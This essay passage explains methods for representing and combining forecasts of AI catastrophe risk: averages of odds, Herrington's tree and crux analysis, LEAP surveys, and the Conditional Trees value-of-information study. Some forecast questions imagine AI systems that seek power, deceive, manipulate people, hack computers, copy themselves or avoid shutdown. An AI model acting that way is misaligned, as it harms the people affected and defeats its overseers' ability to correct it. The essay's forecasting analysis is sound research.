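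Other ranges describe vagueness rather than a fact she could discover. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a person who would bet on an event at odds that imply a 1% chance and against it at odds that imply a 10% chance, but would refuse every bet in between. It compares this person with someone who has no opinion and consults two experts, who answer 1% and 10%. A bar from 1% to 10% could mean that one person can't settle on a number, or that two experts disagree, though each may be sure of their own.

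Even a single person's 25% can come from very different states of knowledge. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests dividing a forecast into evidence for an outcome, evidence against it, and ignorance. If a six-sided die has a star on one face, two blank faces, and three hidden faces, the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and ignorance is 3/6. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for a star by the total evidence for and against it, which gives 1/3.

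| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed forecaster | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Poorly informed forecaster | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% |

These forecasts look very different when drawn as bars with three segments. The 25% in the second forecast is also fragile, because raising the evidence for catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3% would double the probability to 50%.

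Lohn distrusts the more common solution, a curve that spreads belief over possible probabilities, because whoever draws it has to choose a shape that the evidence rarely justifies. But experts would have to make up the three-part figures too, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each forecast is ignorance, the combined evidence for catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming.

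### Two ways to carry ranges through a tree

In Herrington's tree of AI dangers, users can put a range on each probability and choose between two rules for calculating the range of the total. For example, a chain might have three steps, each with a range of 20% to 80%.

The worst-case rule treats these figures as the lowest and highest possible probabilities. Multiplying the three low ends gives 0.8%, and multiplying the three high ends gives 51.2%, so the combined probability could be anywhere between them.

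The other rule, which the tool calls "independent", treats 20% and 80% as the 10th and 90th percentiles of each step's probability. For each step, the software fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100%, to those percentiles. It then draws a random probability for each step, multiplies the three, and repeats this many times. The middle 80% of the products runs from about 2% to 27%.

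The worst-case band is wider because its ends assume that all three steps are at the same extreme. When each step is drawn separately at random, all three land in their top tenths only once in a thousand tries. A high draw on one step usually comes with middling or low draws on the others, so the random band is narrower, even though each step's draws fall outside its range a fifth of the time.

But drawing each probability separately assumes that errors in different steps are unrelated. If the forecaster has underestimated how hard AI is to control, she may have set all three probabilities too low. In the extreme case, where the three always rise and fall together, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the total are 0.8% and 51.2%, the same as the worst-case band. Herrington generally recommends the random rule and suggests the worst-case rule for users who want to see everything they consider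 plausible. When the steps in a chain share a cause, the right band is probably wider than the random rule's and narrower than the worst-case rule's.

### Two averages of the same spread

A simpler version of this chain shows why the choice of average matters. Suppose each of three independent steps has a probability of either 20% or 80%, with equal chances. The eight equally likely combinations give four different overall probabilities.

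| Steps at 80% | Probability that all three happen | Combinations out of 8 | Contribution to the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1 | 0.1 points |
| One | 3.2% | 3 | 1.2 points |
| Two | 12.8% | 3 | 4.8 points |
| Three | 51.2% | 1 | 6.4 points |

The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of the eight results is 12.5%. The geometric mean, which is the eighth root of their product, is 6.4%. Half of the combinations give 3.2% or less, and the highest result accounts for more than half of the arithmetic mean.

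The spread is lopsided because a step with a low probability sharply reduces the total, and a step with a high probability can't raise it again. A step with a probability of 10% cuts the total to a tenth, but even a step with a probability of 100% leaves it unchanged.

The forecaster would get the same arithmetic mean, 12.5%, if she ignored the spread and multiplied the three averages of 50% together. As long as the steps are independent, adding uncertainty around each average doesn't change the average of the product. A shared cause does change it, as in the example of the multiple-stage fallacy. If the three steps always move together, only the totals of 0.8% and 51.2% remain, and the arithmetic mean rises to 26%. The geometric mean stays at 6.4%, so it doesn't reflect that the shared cause roughly doubles the risk.

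### How Froolow got 1.6%

In 2022 Froolow, a pseudonymous writer with a background in health economics, applied this kind of reasoning to Carlsmith's chain. He was entering a competition in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

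Froolow surveyed 42 readers of forums and blogs where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's six questions by assuming that advanced AI would be invented, removing the 2070 deadline, and adding a step to exclude AIs that people deliberately instruct to cause extinction. Each respondent gave one probability per question.

He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each took one randomly chosen person's answer to the first question, another randomly chosen person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers together. About a third of the simulated risks were below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%. As in the three-step example, there were many low results and a few very high ones.

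Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. In the three-step example it gives 6.9%, close to the probabilities' geometric mean of 6.4%. The arithmetic mean of Froolow's simulations was 9.65%, six times his headline figure.

He borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained 10 billion other civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, yet half the time there would be none. The average can therefore be a poor guide to whether any exist.

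### The case for the arithmetic mean

Froolow's critics replied that the same reasoning doesn't work for the probability of a single event. Suppose someone sells tickets that pay £1 if all three steps in the example happen. Across the eight equally likely combinations, the average payout is 12.5 pence. A seller who used the geometric mean of the odds would charge 6.9 pence and expect to lose 5.6 pence on each ticket. For the same reason, the arithmetic mean is the relevant number for anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

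Froolow's own chart leads to the same conclusion. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, those cases alone contribute more than 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. That is already more than 1.6%.

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify for combining forecasts from different people. Its defenders cite two large comparisons with real outcomes in which it was more accurate than the ordinary average. It makes sense if each forecaster has evidence that the others lack, while the ordinary average makes more sense if only one forecaster's view of the world is right and nobody knows whose. For the two experts who say 1% and 10%, the geometric method gives 3.2% and the ordinary average gives 5.5%. Robins's estimate was 4.9% or 17.4%, depending on the method.

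Froolow said that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that the argument over averages missed his main point, that people should look at the whole distribution. He compared the problem to buying a house in a district where a bad electrician wired some of the homes. A home the electrician wired might have a 50% chance of fire each year, and any other home 1%. A buyer who knows only the average risk might buy expensive insurance, but one who knows who wired the house would either replace the wiring or stop worrying. In the same way, Froolow argued, a world with low AI risk and a world with high AI risk need different policies, and neither policy suits the average.

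This is a good reason to draw the distribution, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right summary of it. The house example also depends on a fact we could discover, namely who did the wiring. It is much less clear what fact would distinguish Froolow's low-risk simulations from his high-risk ones.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

Froolow's survey didn't let respondents say how unsure they were about their probabilities. One reader imagined two respondents who would both answer 50%. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and the second thinks there is an even chance that alignment is very easy (a 1% risk) or very hard (a 99% risk). A group of people like the first would produce the same chart as a group like the second, although only the second group thinks we might be living in a low-risk world.

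The spread in Froolow's chart therefore comes entirely from differences between people and from mixing their answers. Another critic imagined an optimist who gives each of six steps a 10% chance and a pessimist who gives each step 99%. Multiplying the steps gives overall probabilities of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from the two people lowers the average to 2.6%. Of the 64 possible combinations, 62 mix the two people's answers into a forecast that neither of them holds.

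Froolow's respondents were less consistent than these two, but the mixing still affected his results. At a reader's suggestion, he multiplied each respondent's own six answers together and compared the products with his simulations.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | about 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

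He judged these differences tolerable when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. But keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean risk. Most of the gap between 17.3% and 1.6% comes from the choice of average, and some of the rest comes from treating a person's optimism about one step as unrelated to their optimism about the next.

The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Froolow, at another reader's request, dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question.

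### Two camps or one unsure crowd

Survey researchers have to ask each person for more than one number to separate individual doubt from disagreement. Murphy and colleagues do this with LEAP, the expert panel that also answered the TRS question. For quantities such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, they ask each panelist for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and fit a curve through them. They then pool the curves into one distribution, which shows the full range of outcomes that the panel considers possible.

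A pooled chart can hide differences between panels of experts. Suppose the share of work hours will be either 10% or 50%. Three different panels of 100 experts could produce the same pooled chart, with half the probability on each outcome and an average share of 30%.

| Panel | What each expert believes | Variance due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain camps | 50 experts are sure of 10%, and 50 are sure of 50% | 100% |
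| Two leaning camps | 50 experts put 85% on the low outcome, and 50 put 85% on the high one | 49% |
| One unsure crowd | All 100 experts put half on each outcome | 0% |

The last column uses a rule called the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variance of a pooled distribution has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

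In the leaning camps, the experts' mean forecasts are 16% and 44%, each 14 points from the overall mean of 30%. The variance between people is therefore 14², or 196. Both possible outcomes are 20 points from the overall mean, so the total variance is 20², or 400. Disagreement accounts for 196/400, or 49%, of the total variance.

Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance, and individual doubt for 49%, across all the questions in LEAP's first three surveys that let experts express uncertainty. On average, the panel is therefore more like the leaning camps than either of the other two, although experts' views may be spread out smoothly rather than split into two groups. Members of the public disagreed more relative to their individual doubt, which accounted for only 37% of the variance.

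The balance also varies by question. Individual doubt accounted for 53% of the variance among experts on AI-assisted work hours in 2030, and 41% on the share of new drug sales that year from drugs discovered with AI. A chart with a single shaded band would not show this difference.

These percentages depend on the fitted curves. Panelists give no figures below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the software extrapolates the tails, and variance is especially sensitive to them. Murphy and colleagues warn that a pooled distribution may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts, because pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one.

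They therefore report two simpler ranges that need no fitted curves. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts gave best guesses between 9% and 30%, which measures disagreement. The experts' median 25th percentile was 9% and their median 75th percentile was 28%, which gives a rough idea of how unsure individual experts were. A chart could show these ranges as two bars, one above the other. For the two certain camps, the disagreement bar would be long and the doubt bar very short, while the unsure crowd would show the reverse.

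LEAP can't do the same for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular event will happen by 2040, because each panelist gives only one probability. The spread of those answers shows how much the experts disagree, but an expert who answers 50% after years of study looks the same as one who answers 50% because they have no idea.

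## How can a picture show where people disagree and what would change their minds?

If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and another at 50%, they may differ about when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, or how well governments will respond. The size of the gap doesn't explain why they disagree. The simplest way to find out is to ask both of them the same questions and compare the answers.

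### A fixed list of claims

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a one-page chart called the AI Views Snapshot to show where people disagree about AI. He thought that arguments about AI on Twitter focused too much on which tribe people belonged to, and he wanted more specific claims and probabilities. The chart lists about a dozen claims, and people shade ranges of probability beside each one. They can also mark the ranges they think a reasonable and informed person could hold, to show which opposing views they take seriously.

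Most of the claims concern "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Two give dates for its arrival, 2035 and 2100. Other claims are that AIs will be able to disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival, that they will do so, that researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem, and that governments will handle the risk reasonably.

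Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, filled in a chart and posted it, which led to the kind of conversation Bensinger had hoped for. A more worried reader could see at once that he and Tang differed most about alignment and governments, and asked about those. Tang replied that policymakers were already becoming aware of the risk and, judging by the pandemic, could act quickly once a harm affected the whole of society.

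Another reader noticed that Tang seemed to contradict himself by giving STEM+ AI a 99% chance of existing by 2035 but only a 1% chance of existing by 2100. The probability can fall because STEM+ AI is defined by comparison with human scientists, so an AI can stop qualifying without getting any worse. Tang meant that human scientists would improve so much, by working together better, that no AI would still outclass them in 2100.

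Readers found other claims with more than one meaning. One was that the first STEM+ AI will disempower humanity within three months, which combines a question about speed with a question about misalignment. If the two are independent, someone who gives a sudden takeoff a 50% chance and misalignment a 10% chance would answer 5%, and so would someone who gives a sudden takeoff 10% and misalignment 50%. The reader who raised this also wondered whether an aligned AI that took over and created a tolerable utopia would count as disempowering humanity.

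Another claim is that if AI wipes out humanity and colonises the universe, the future will go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better. One reader imagined that an AI-only future had a 1% chance of being great and a human future had a 40% chance, and that either would otherwise be mediocre. The claim then has a probability of 1% if it means that the AI future will be great, but about 60% if it means that the AI future will be at least as good as the human one would have been, because most human futures are mediocre too.

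Even if every claim were clear, the answers, like LEAP's, would be marginal probabilities, which don't determine a joint distribution. Two people could both see a 30% chance that STEM+ AI disempowers humanity and a 60% chance that researchers solve alignment, although only one of them thinks solving alignment would prevent disempowerment. That person has much more reason to fund alignment research, but both people's charts would look the same.

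A fixed list can also miss the question that matters most. One reader found that people who weren't worried about AI usually expected far more money and effort to go into safety before anyone built human-level AI. The reader suggested adding the claim that the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety will grow tenfold by 2030. And when two charts differ on several claims, they don't show which difference most affects the overall forecasts.

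### A tree for two people

Herrington's tree connects each answer to a total, so it can measure how much each difference in answers affects that total. Herrington and the other participants at AI Safety Camp wanted a structure that everyone could accept, whatever they believed about AI. They called this "worldview independence" and concluded that every part of the tree had to be a mathematical statement. The basic piece of the tree divides all possible worlds into two sets, and users estimate how likely each set is and how likely the danger is within it.

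The danger might be an existential catastrophe within 30 years, but users can change the danger and the deadline. They can also label their figures as an inside view, based on their own detailed model of what will happen, or an outside view, which allows for things that model leaves out.

The tree repeats this step four times, each time dividing one branch from the step before.

| Worlds divided | Question |
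|---|---|
| All worlds | Does AI make the danger more likely? |
| Worlds where it does | Does most of the danger come from one AI or from several? |
| Worlds where it comes from one AI | Does that AI have an internal model of the danger it is causing? |
| Worlds where it has such a model | Does it expect the danger to happen? |

A simple missile-detection system could be dangerous without any model of the danger if a nuclear power trusted it to order retaliation, whereas the misaligned superintelligence of traditional stories understands and expects the catastrophe it causes. The last question also covers a powerful and otherwise aligned AI that makes a terrible mistake. The team hadn't thought much about that possibility before building the tree, and came to consider it significantly more likely. Herrington compares such an AI to humans, who are clever enough to go to the Moon but have still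 changed their planet's climate.

Suppose Carol and Dan each fill in the first two steps of the tree.

| Belief | Carol | Dan | Carol's total with Dan's figure | Dan's total with Carol's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes catastrophe more likely | 80% | 40% | 13% | 17% |
| If so, most of the danger comes from one AI | 50% | 50% | 21% | 11% |
| Catastrophe happens in one-AI worlds | 40% | 20% | 13% | 15% |
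| Catastrophe happens in several-AI worlds | 10% | 20% | 25% | 9% |
| Catastrophe happens in the remaining worlds | 5% | 5% | 21% | 11% |

With their own figures, Carol's total is 21% and Dan's is 11%.

Each box below the top of the tree has two numbers. On Carol's "one AI" box, the main number is the probability of both a one-AI world and catastrophe, which is 80% × 50% × 40%, or 16%. The second number assumes that AI already makes catastrophe more likely, so it leaves out the 80% and comes to 20%. Users could easily mix up these two numbers and the 40% that Carol entered for the probability of catastrophe in a one-AI world. They could also misread the thickness of the lines, which represents how likely each kind of world is, not how dangerous it is.

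The tool's sensitivity analysis calculates how fast the total changes as each figure changes (the derivative). Carol puts 40% of her probability on one-AI worlds, so each percentage point she adds to the chance of catastrophe in those worlds adds 0.4 points to her total. The first row of her table divides probability between worlds where AI makes catastrophe more likely, which have a 25% chance of it, and the rest, which have a 5% chance. Moving one percentage point between them changes the total by 0.2 points, half as much.

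Crux analysis puts one person's figure into the other's tree and recalculates the total. The total changes by its sensitivity to that figure multiplied by the size of the disagreement. If Carol accepts Dan's 40% in the first row, where they differ by 40 points, her total falls by 8 points (0.2 × 40). If she accepts his 20% in the third row, where they differ by 20 points, it also falls by 8 points (0.4 × 20). Both rows are therefore worth discussing, even though Carol's total is more sensitive to the third.

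Each swap has two results because the same estimate can matter more in one tree than in the other. Using Carol's 40% in the third row would raise Dan's total by only 4 points, since he puts 20% of his probability on one-AI worlds. In an example from Herrington's tool, one person gives catastrophe a 10% chance in worlds with several dangerous AIs, and another gives it 15%. Swapping these estimates would move their totals by 2.2 and 2.4 points, which implies that they put about 44% and 48% of their probability on such worlds.

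Agreeing on one question can also widen the gap between two people's overall estimates. Carol is more pessimistic than Dan overall but less worried about worlds with several dangerous AIs. If Dan persuades her that catastrophe has a 20% chance in those worlds, her overall estimate rises to 25% and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 14. If she persuades him instead, his overall estimate falls to 9% and the gap grows to 12 points. The tool draws changes that widen the gap as bars pointing left and changes that narrow it as bars pointing right.

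The bars don't add up to the whole disagreement. Swapping Carol's three figures for Dan's one at a time changes her forecast by −8, −8 and +4 points, or −12 in total, but adopting them all at once would lower it by only 10. Each swap also assumes that she changes her mind about only one thing. If Dan convinced her that AI is easy to control, she would probably revise several rows at once.

The first users of the tree objected to its choice of questions. One called the questions about the AI's internal model basically irrelevant, and wanted to know how fast AI would take off, whether current alignment techniques would keep working, and how seriously governments would take the risk. Another said their forecast depended mostly on whether countries would agree to a strong treaty banning such AI and on how hard alignment is. A third thought misaligned superintelligence and accidents with specialised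 systems were too different to belong in the same tree.

Herrington replied that some parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. The question about internal models is included because "AI" also covers old-fashioned programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The main difficulty remains, though. Nobody can dispute that a danger comes from either one AI or several, but few people are arguing about that. If Carol and Dan's underlying disagreement is about takeoff speed, the tool can show only its consequences, spread over several rows. The team debated even the first question, because it is hard to say what it means for AI to make a danger more likely when AI might also reduce other risks, such as climate change.

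The tool lets users compare their views with preset worldviews for well-known people. These presets need particular care because an AI generated them from the people's public statements, and the people have not endorsed them. Any crux between a user and a preset therefore depends on the AI's guess about what that person believes.

### Events that would change a forecast

Crux analysis can point Carol and Dan to a belief, but not to evidence that would settle it. Neither can look up the chance of catastrophe in a one-AI world, so they need an observable event that would change their forecasts if it happened.

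In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected such events by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely by an early date, usually 2030, and that would greatly raise their estimate. They chose the best event, estimated the probability of extinction if it happened, and did the same for later dates such as 2050 and 2070.

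The result is a conditional tree. It branches on whether each event happens, and each tip shows the updated probability of extinction. Unlike those in Carlsmith's chain, the events don't have to be steps towards extinction. For example, a forecaster might take rapid growth in AI companies' revenue as a sign that dangerous AI is closer.

The interviews produced 75 questions. A team of writers added thresholds and rules to make them precise enough to settle. One expert's worry that AI would deprive many people of control over their own lives became a question with five possible triggers. One trigger is AI systems preventing at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The writers never finished wording some of the other questions.

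Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions. They later spent about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set, which eventually included 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also took part, but they had less time, so each answered three or six questions, and no question received more than six expert answers.

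### Measuring the value of an answer

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast. An event that would shock her but almost certainly won't happen has a low value, and so does a likely event that would leave her forecast where it was. Writing C for the event and U for extinction, the formula is:

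value of information = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D[p, q] = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Someone who is already nearly certain that AI won't cause extinction can't learn much from any question. The researchers therefore divided each result by the most that person could possibly learn, which is the value of being told for certain whether extinction will happen:

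maximum = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − [1 − P(U)] × log₂[1 − P(U)]

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. They gave the question about people losing control over their lives only a 0.5% chance of a "yes", but a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk to 10%. A "no" would lower it from 0.1% to about 0.05%, because half of the original risk came from futures with a "yes" (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).

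| Answer | Probability | Risk of extinction afterwards | D | Probability × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5% | 10% | 0.529 | 0.00264 |
| No | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.00022 | 0.00022 |

The value of information is the sum of the last column, 0.00286. For someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1%, the maximum is 0.0114, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The answer to this question would be worth 25% as much to them.

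The measure gives great weight to rare, dramatic events. An event with a 40% chance of happening that would raise the same person's risk estimate from 0.1% to 0.15% would have only about 1% of the maximum value, roughly a twenty-fifth as much as the first event. If we instead compare how many percentage points the forecast would move on average, the first event is only about two and a half times as informative as the second. A different formula could produce a different ranking.

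The probabilities also have to be consistent. If the overall risk is 0.1% and an event has a 40% chance of happening, the risk given that event can't be higher than 0.25%. Forecasters often broke this rule at first, so the survey software checked their answers and prompted them to try again when the numbers were inconsistent.

### What the ratings showed

On average, superforecasters rated the interview questions due to be settled by 2030 nine times as informative as the popular platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven to one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

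The single 25% rating accounts for some of this difference, but not most of it. The other seven superforecasters gave that question an average of about 0.5%. If we use that figure instead, the near-term interview questions average about 0.8% of the maximum, which is still six or seven times the 0.12% average for the platform questions.

A more serious problem is that the comparison was uneven. McCaslin and colleagues chose most of the interview questions because they had scored well in a first round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. People like to forecast events that interest them in their own right, such as whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess, and that question scored 0.00%. The result shows that popularity is a poor guide to which questions would change a forecast about extinction, but not that an hour's interview is the best way to find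 better ones.

Experts and superforecasters found different questions informative. The table gives some of the average scores, as percentages of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of voting, travel, money, housing or work by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
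| Developers disable an AI that seeks power by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Extinction-level pathogens look feasible and cheap by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI spending is huge, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned human-level AI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, while questions about alignment were the most informative for experts. If no aligned human-level AI existed by 2070, experts would on average raise their risk estimate, multiplying it by 1.5, but superforecasters would lower theirs, multiplying it by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters may have imagined a world without any human-level AI, while experts presumably pictured one where it existed and was misaligned.

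A reader of the study's online summary was surprised that experts would become more worried if AI locked people out of public life, because such a warning could also push governments to act. The researchers replied that only a few experts had rated the question, and that this kind of harm might not provoke a useful response or might be hard to recover from. In another of their studies, worried participants said they would become less worried after AI caused escalating disasters, mostly because they expected society to react.

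These rankings are fragile. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant, and for every question, at least one respondent would learn little or nothing from the answer. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick ratings and their longer ones two months later was only 0.03. All of them had scored AI revenue growth at zero in the first round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the next round. The person who gave the 25% rating had previously scored the same question at 1.8%. Ratings of the later questions were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, although this fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 for the questions with low scores.

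The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at 16.8%. The groups also differed in professional training and forecasting skill, so the study can't separate the effects of these from the effects of being worried.

### When averages become a tree

Drawing a group's beliefs as one conditional tree also distorts them. On average, the experts gave the question about AI locking people out a 37% chance of a "yes", which would multiply their risk estimate by 1.9. Their overall average risk was about 17%, so the "yes" branch would end at 32%. If one person held those average beliefs, the question would have about 10% of the maximum value. But when McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value for each expert separately and averaged the results, they got only 1.3%.

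The two methods differ because averaging the parts first mixes different people's answers, as Froolow's simulations did. The expert who reacted unusually strongly to this question would triple their risk estimate after a "yes" but gave that answer only a 5% chance. The averaged tree therefore makes the event look far more informative than it is to a typical member of the group.

The researchers built a tree for the superforecasters that took account of how events combine. They asked seven superforecasters about four high-scoring questions together, which gives 16 possible combinations of answers. If all four came out badly, the group's risk estimate would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its starting value. A simplified version of the tree keeps only the questions about pathogens and mass deaths. The group gave a 2.8% chance that both events would happen,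 in which case its risk estimate would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%.

The starting figure of 0.94% was much higher than the 0.25% in the earlier survey, mainly because one person had raised their estimate from 1% to 4.2%. That change added almost half a percentage point to the average of the seven estimates.

### Why few questions close the gap

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions whose answers would do both. The project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

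One of the best questions they found for 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Closing the gap is hard partly because a question can be very informative to both people without bringing them closer on average. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 1%, and they agree that some event has a 50% chance. Both would double their estimate if it happened and drop to zero if it didn't. The gap between them, now 19 points, would become either 38 points or zero, so the average would still be 19.

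This is true in general. If two people agree on how likely an event is, then on average they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer together. A good crux needs an event that they expect to turn out differently:

| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 80% | 24% | 4% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

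Now the gap narrows from 19 points to 14 if the event happens and to 3.5 if it doesn't, because one side will have been surprised. One of the strongest questions in the project was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would take a demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument, and the worried group would be reassured if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

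The two groups disagreed less about the distant future than about this century. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider list of bad outcomes, including very low wellbeing and large falls in population, the worried group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how quickly things will happen, and the answer to a question about 2030 can settle only a small part of it.

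In this project, too, the worried group preferred questions about alignment, while the sceptics preferred ones about lethal technology and harmful AI behaviour. This result does not independently support the ratings in *Conditional Trees*, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both studies and the experts came from the same pool of candidates.

### Waiting for the answers

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the study's most informative questions to the public, along with the question about extinction. Manifold did the same. Neither site appears to have settled any of them, and few people have taken part.

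In undated readings, 12 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave a 70% chance that developers would shut down an AI for seeking power, compared with 54% from the study's experts and 38% from its superforecasters. Five traders on Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* put the chance that AI would exclude many people from public life at 34%.

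Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* goes further and lets traders bet on how each answer would change the probability of extinction. It apparently has only two traders, and its prices are barely consistent. They imply a 13% chance of extinction if AI revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall probability must be between 5% and 13%. They also imply a 45% chance if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't, so it must be between 13% and 45%. Both ranges can be right only if the overall probability is exactly 13%, which would require revenue to be certain to keep doubling and a shutdown to be impossible.

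Some of the study's questions could be answered "yes" well before their deadlines. The question about deceptive AI by 2030 would be answered "yes" if a leading laboratory publicly reported that one of its most advanced systems had behaved deceptively. The same is true of the question about power-seeking if a system that cost at least $5 million to develop tried, for example, to manipulate people or hack a computer, and its developers then tried to disable it. A minor incident could meet either condition while giving forecasters little evidence about extinction.

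The study's central assumption is that people know how they would react to events that haven't happened yet. McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing this once the 2030 questions have answers, by asking the same forecasters for new probabilities and comparing them with the ones they had predicted they would give.

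## What do readers take from these pictures?

Someone who fills in a tree or a chart knows what its marks mean, but most readers see only the finished picture. They have to work out whether a dot stands for a person, a story or a share of probability, and whether "23%" is a chance or a proportion. Experiments with bus times, hurricane maps and election forecasts show where readers go wrong. Two surveys about AI show how much the wording of a question or the form of the answer can change the number in the picture.

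### Dots, moving draws and cones

A quantile dotplot shows a probability distribution as equally likely dots, stacked above the values they represent. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. If three of the 20 are to the left of "8 minutes" on a chart of bus arrivals, there is a 15% chance that the bus will come within eight minutes. A passenger who needs that long to reach the stop can count the dots and decide whether to run.

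Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested this in 2018 by paying people according to how well they decided when to catch a bus. People shown 50 dots made decisions worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, five percentage points more than those shown no information about uncertainty. *Swaying the Public?*, by Yang, Cai and colleagues, summarises earlier research with similar results, in which people usually read displays with countable marks at least as well as smooth curves.

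Animation can help when a question involves several quantities. In 2015 Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar tested animated charts that show one possible outcome per frame. Viewers judged how often one quantity would be higher than another much more accurately with these charts than with error bars or with violin plots, which draw each quantity's distribution as a shape. For most questions about a single quantity, the three kinds of chart worked about equally well.

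This makes sense because error bars show marginal distributions, while each frame is a draw from the joint distribution. An animation of the invented forecaster's beliefs would show "AI, catastrophic" in about 18 frames out of 100 and "no AI, catastrophic" in about two. Viewers could notice that catastrophes nearly always come with AI, which her stacked bar doesn't show. But they would have to wait for rare outcomes. At two frames a second, a disaster with a probability of 0.3% would appear about once every three minutes.

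The US National Hurricane Center's forecast cone is probably the best-known picture of uncertainty about a single event. It starts at a storm's current position and widens along the expected path because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be in several days. Many readers think the widening means the storm itself will grow. Forecasters have traditionally set the cone's width so that the storm's centre stays inside about two-thirds of the time. People just outside the cone may feel safe, although the centre can leave it and the storm's winds reach far beyond its centre.

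In 2017 Lace Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Sarah Creem-Regehr compared summary pictures like the cone with bundles of individual storm tracks. People misread the summary's width as the size of the storm. The tracks gave people a better idea of the spread, but people could put too much weight on a single track when judging the danger at a particular place.

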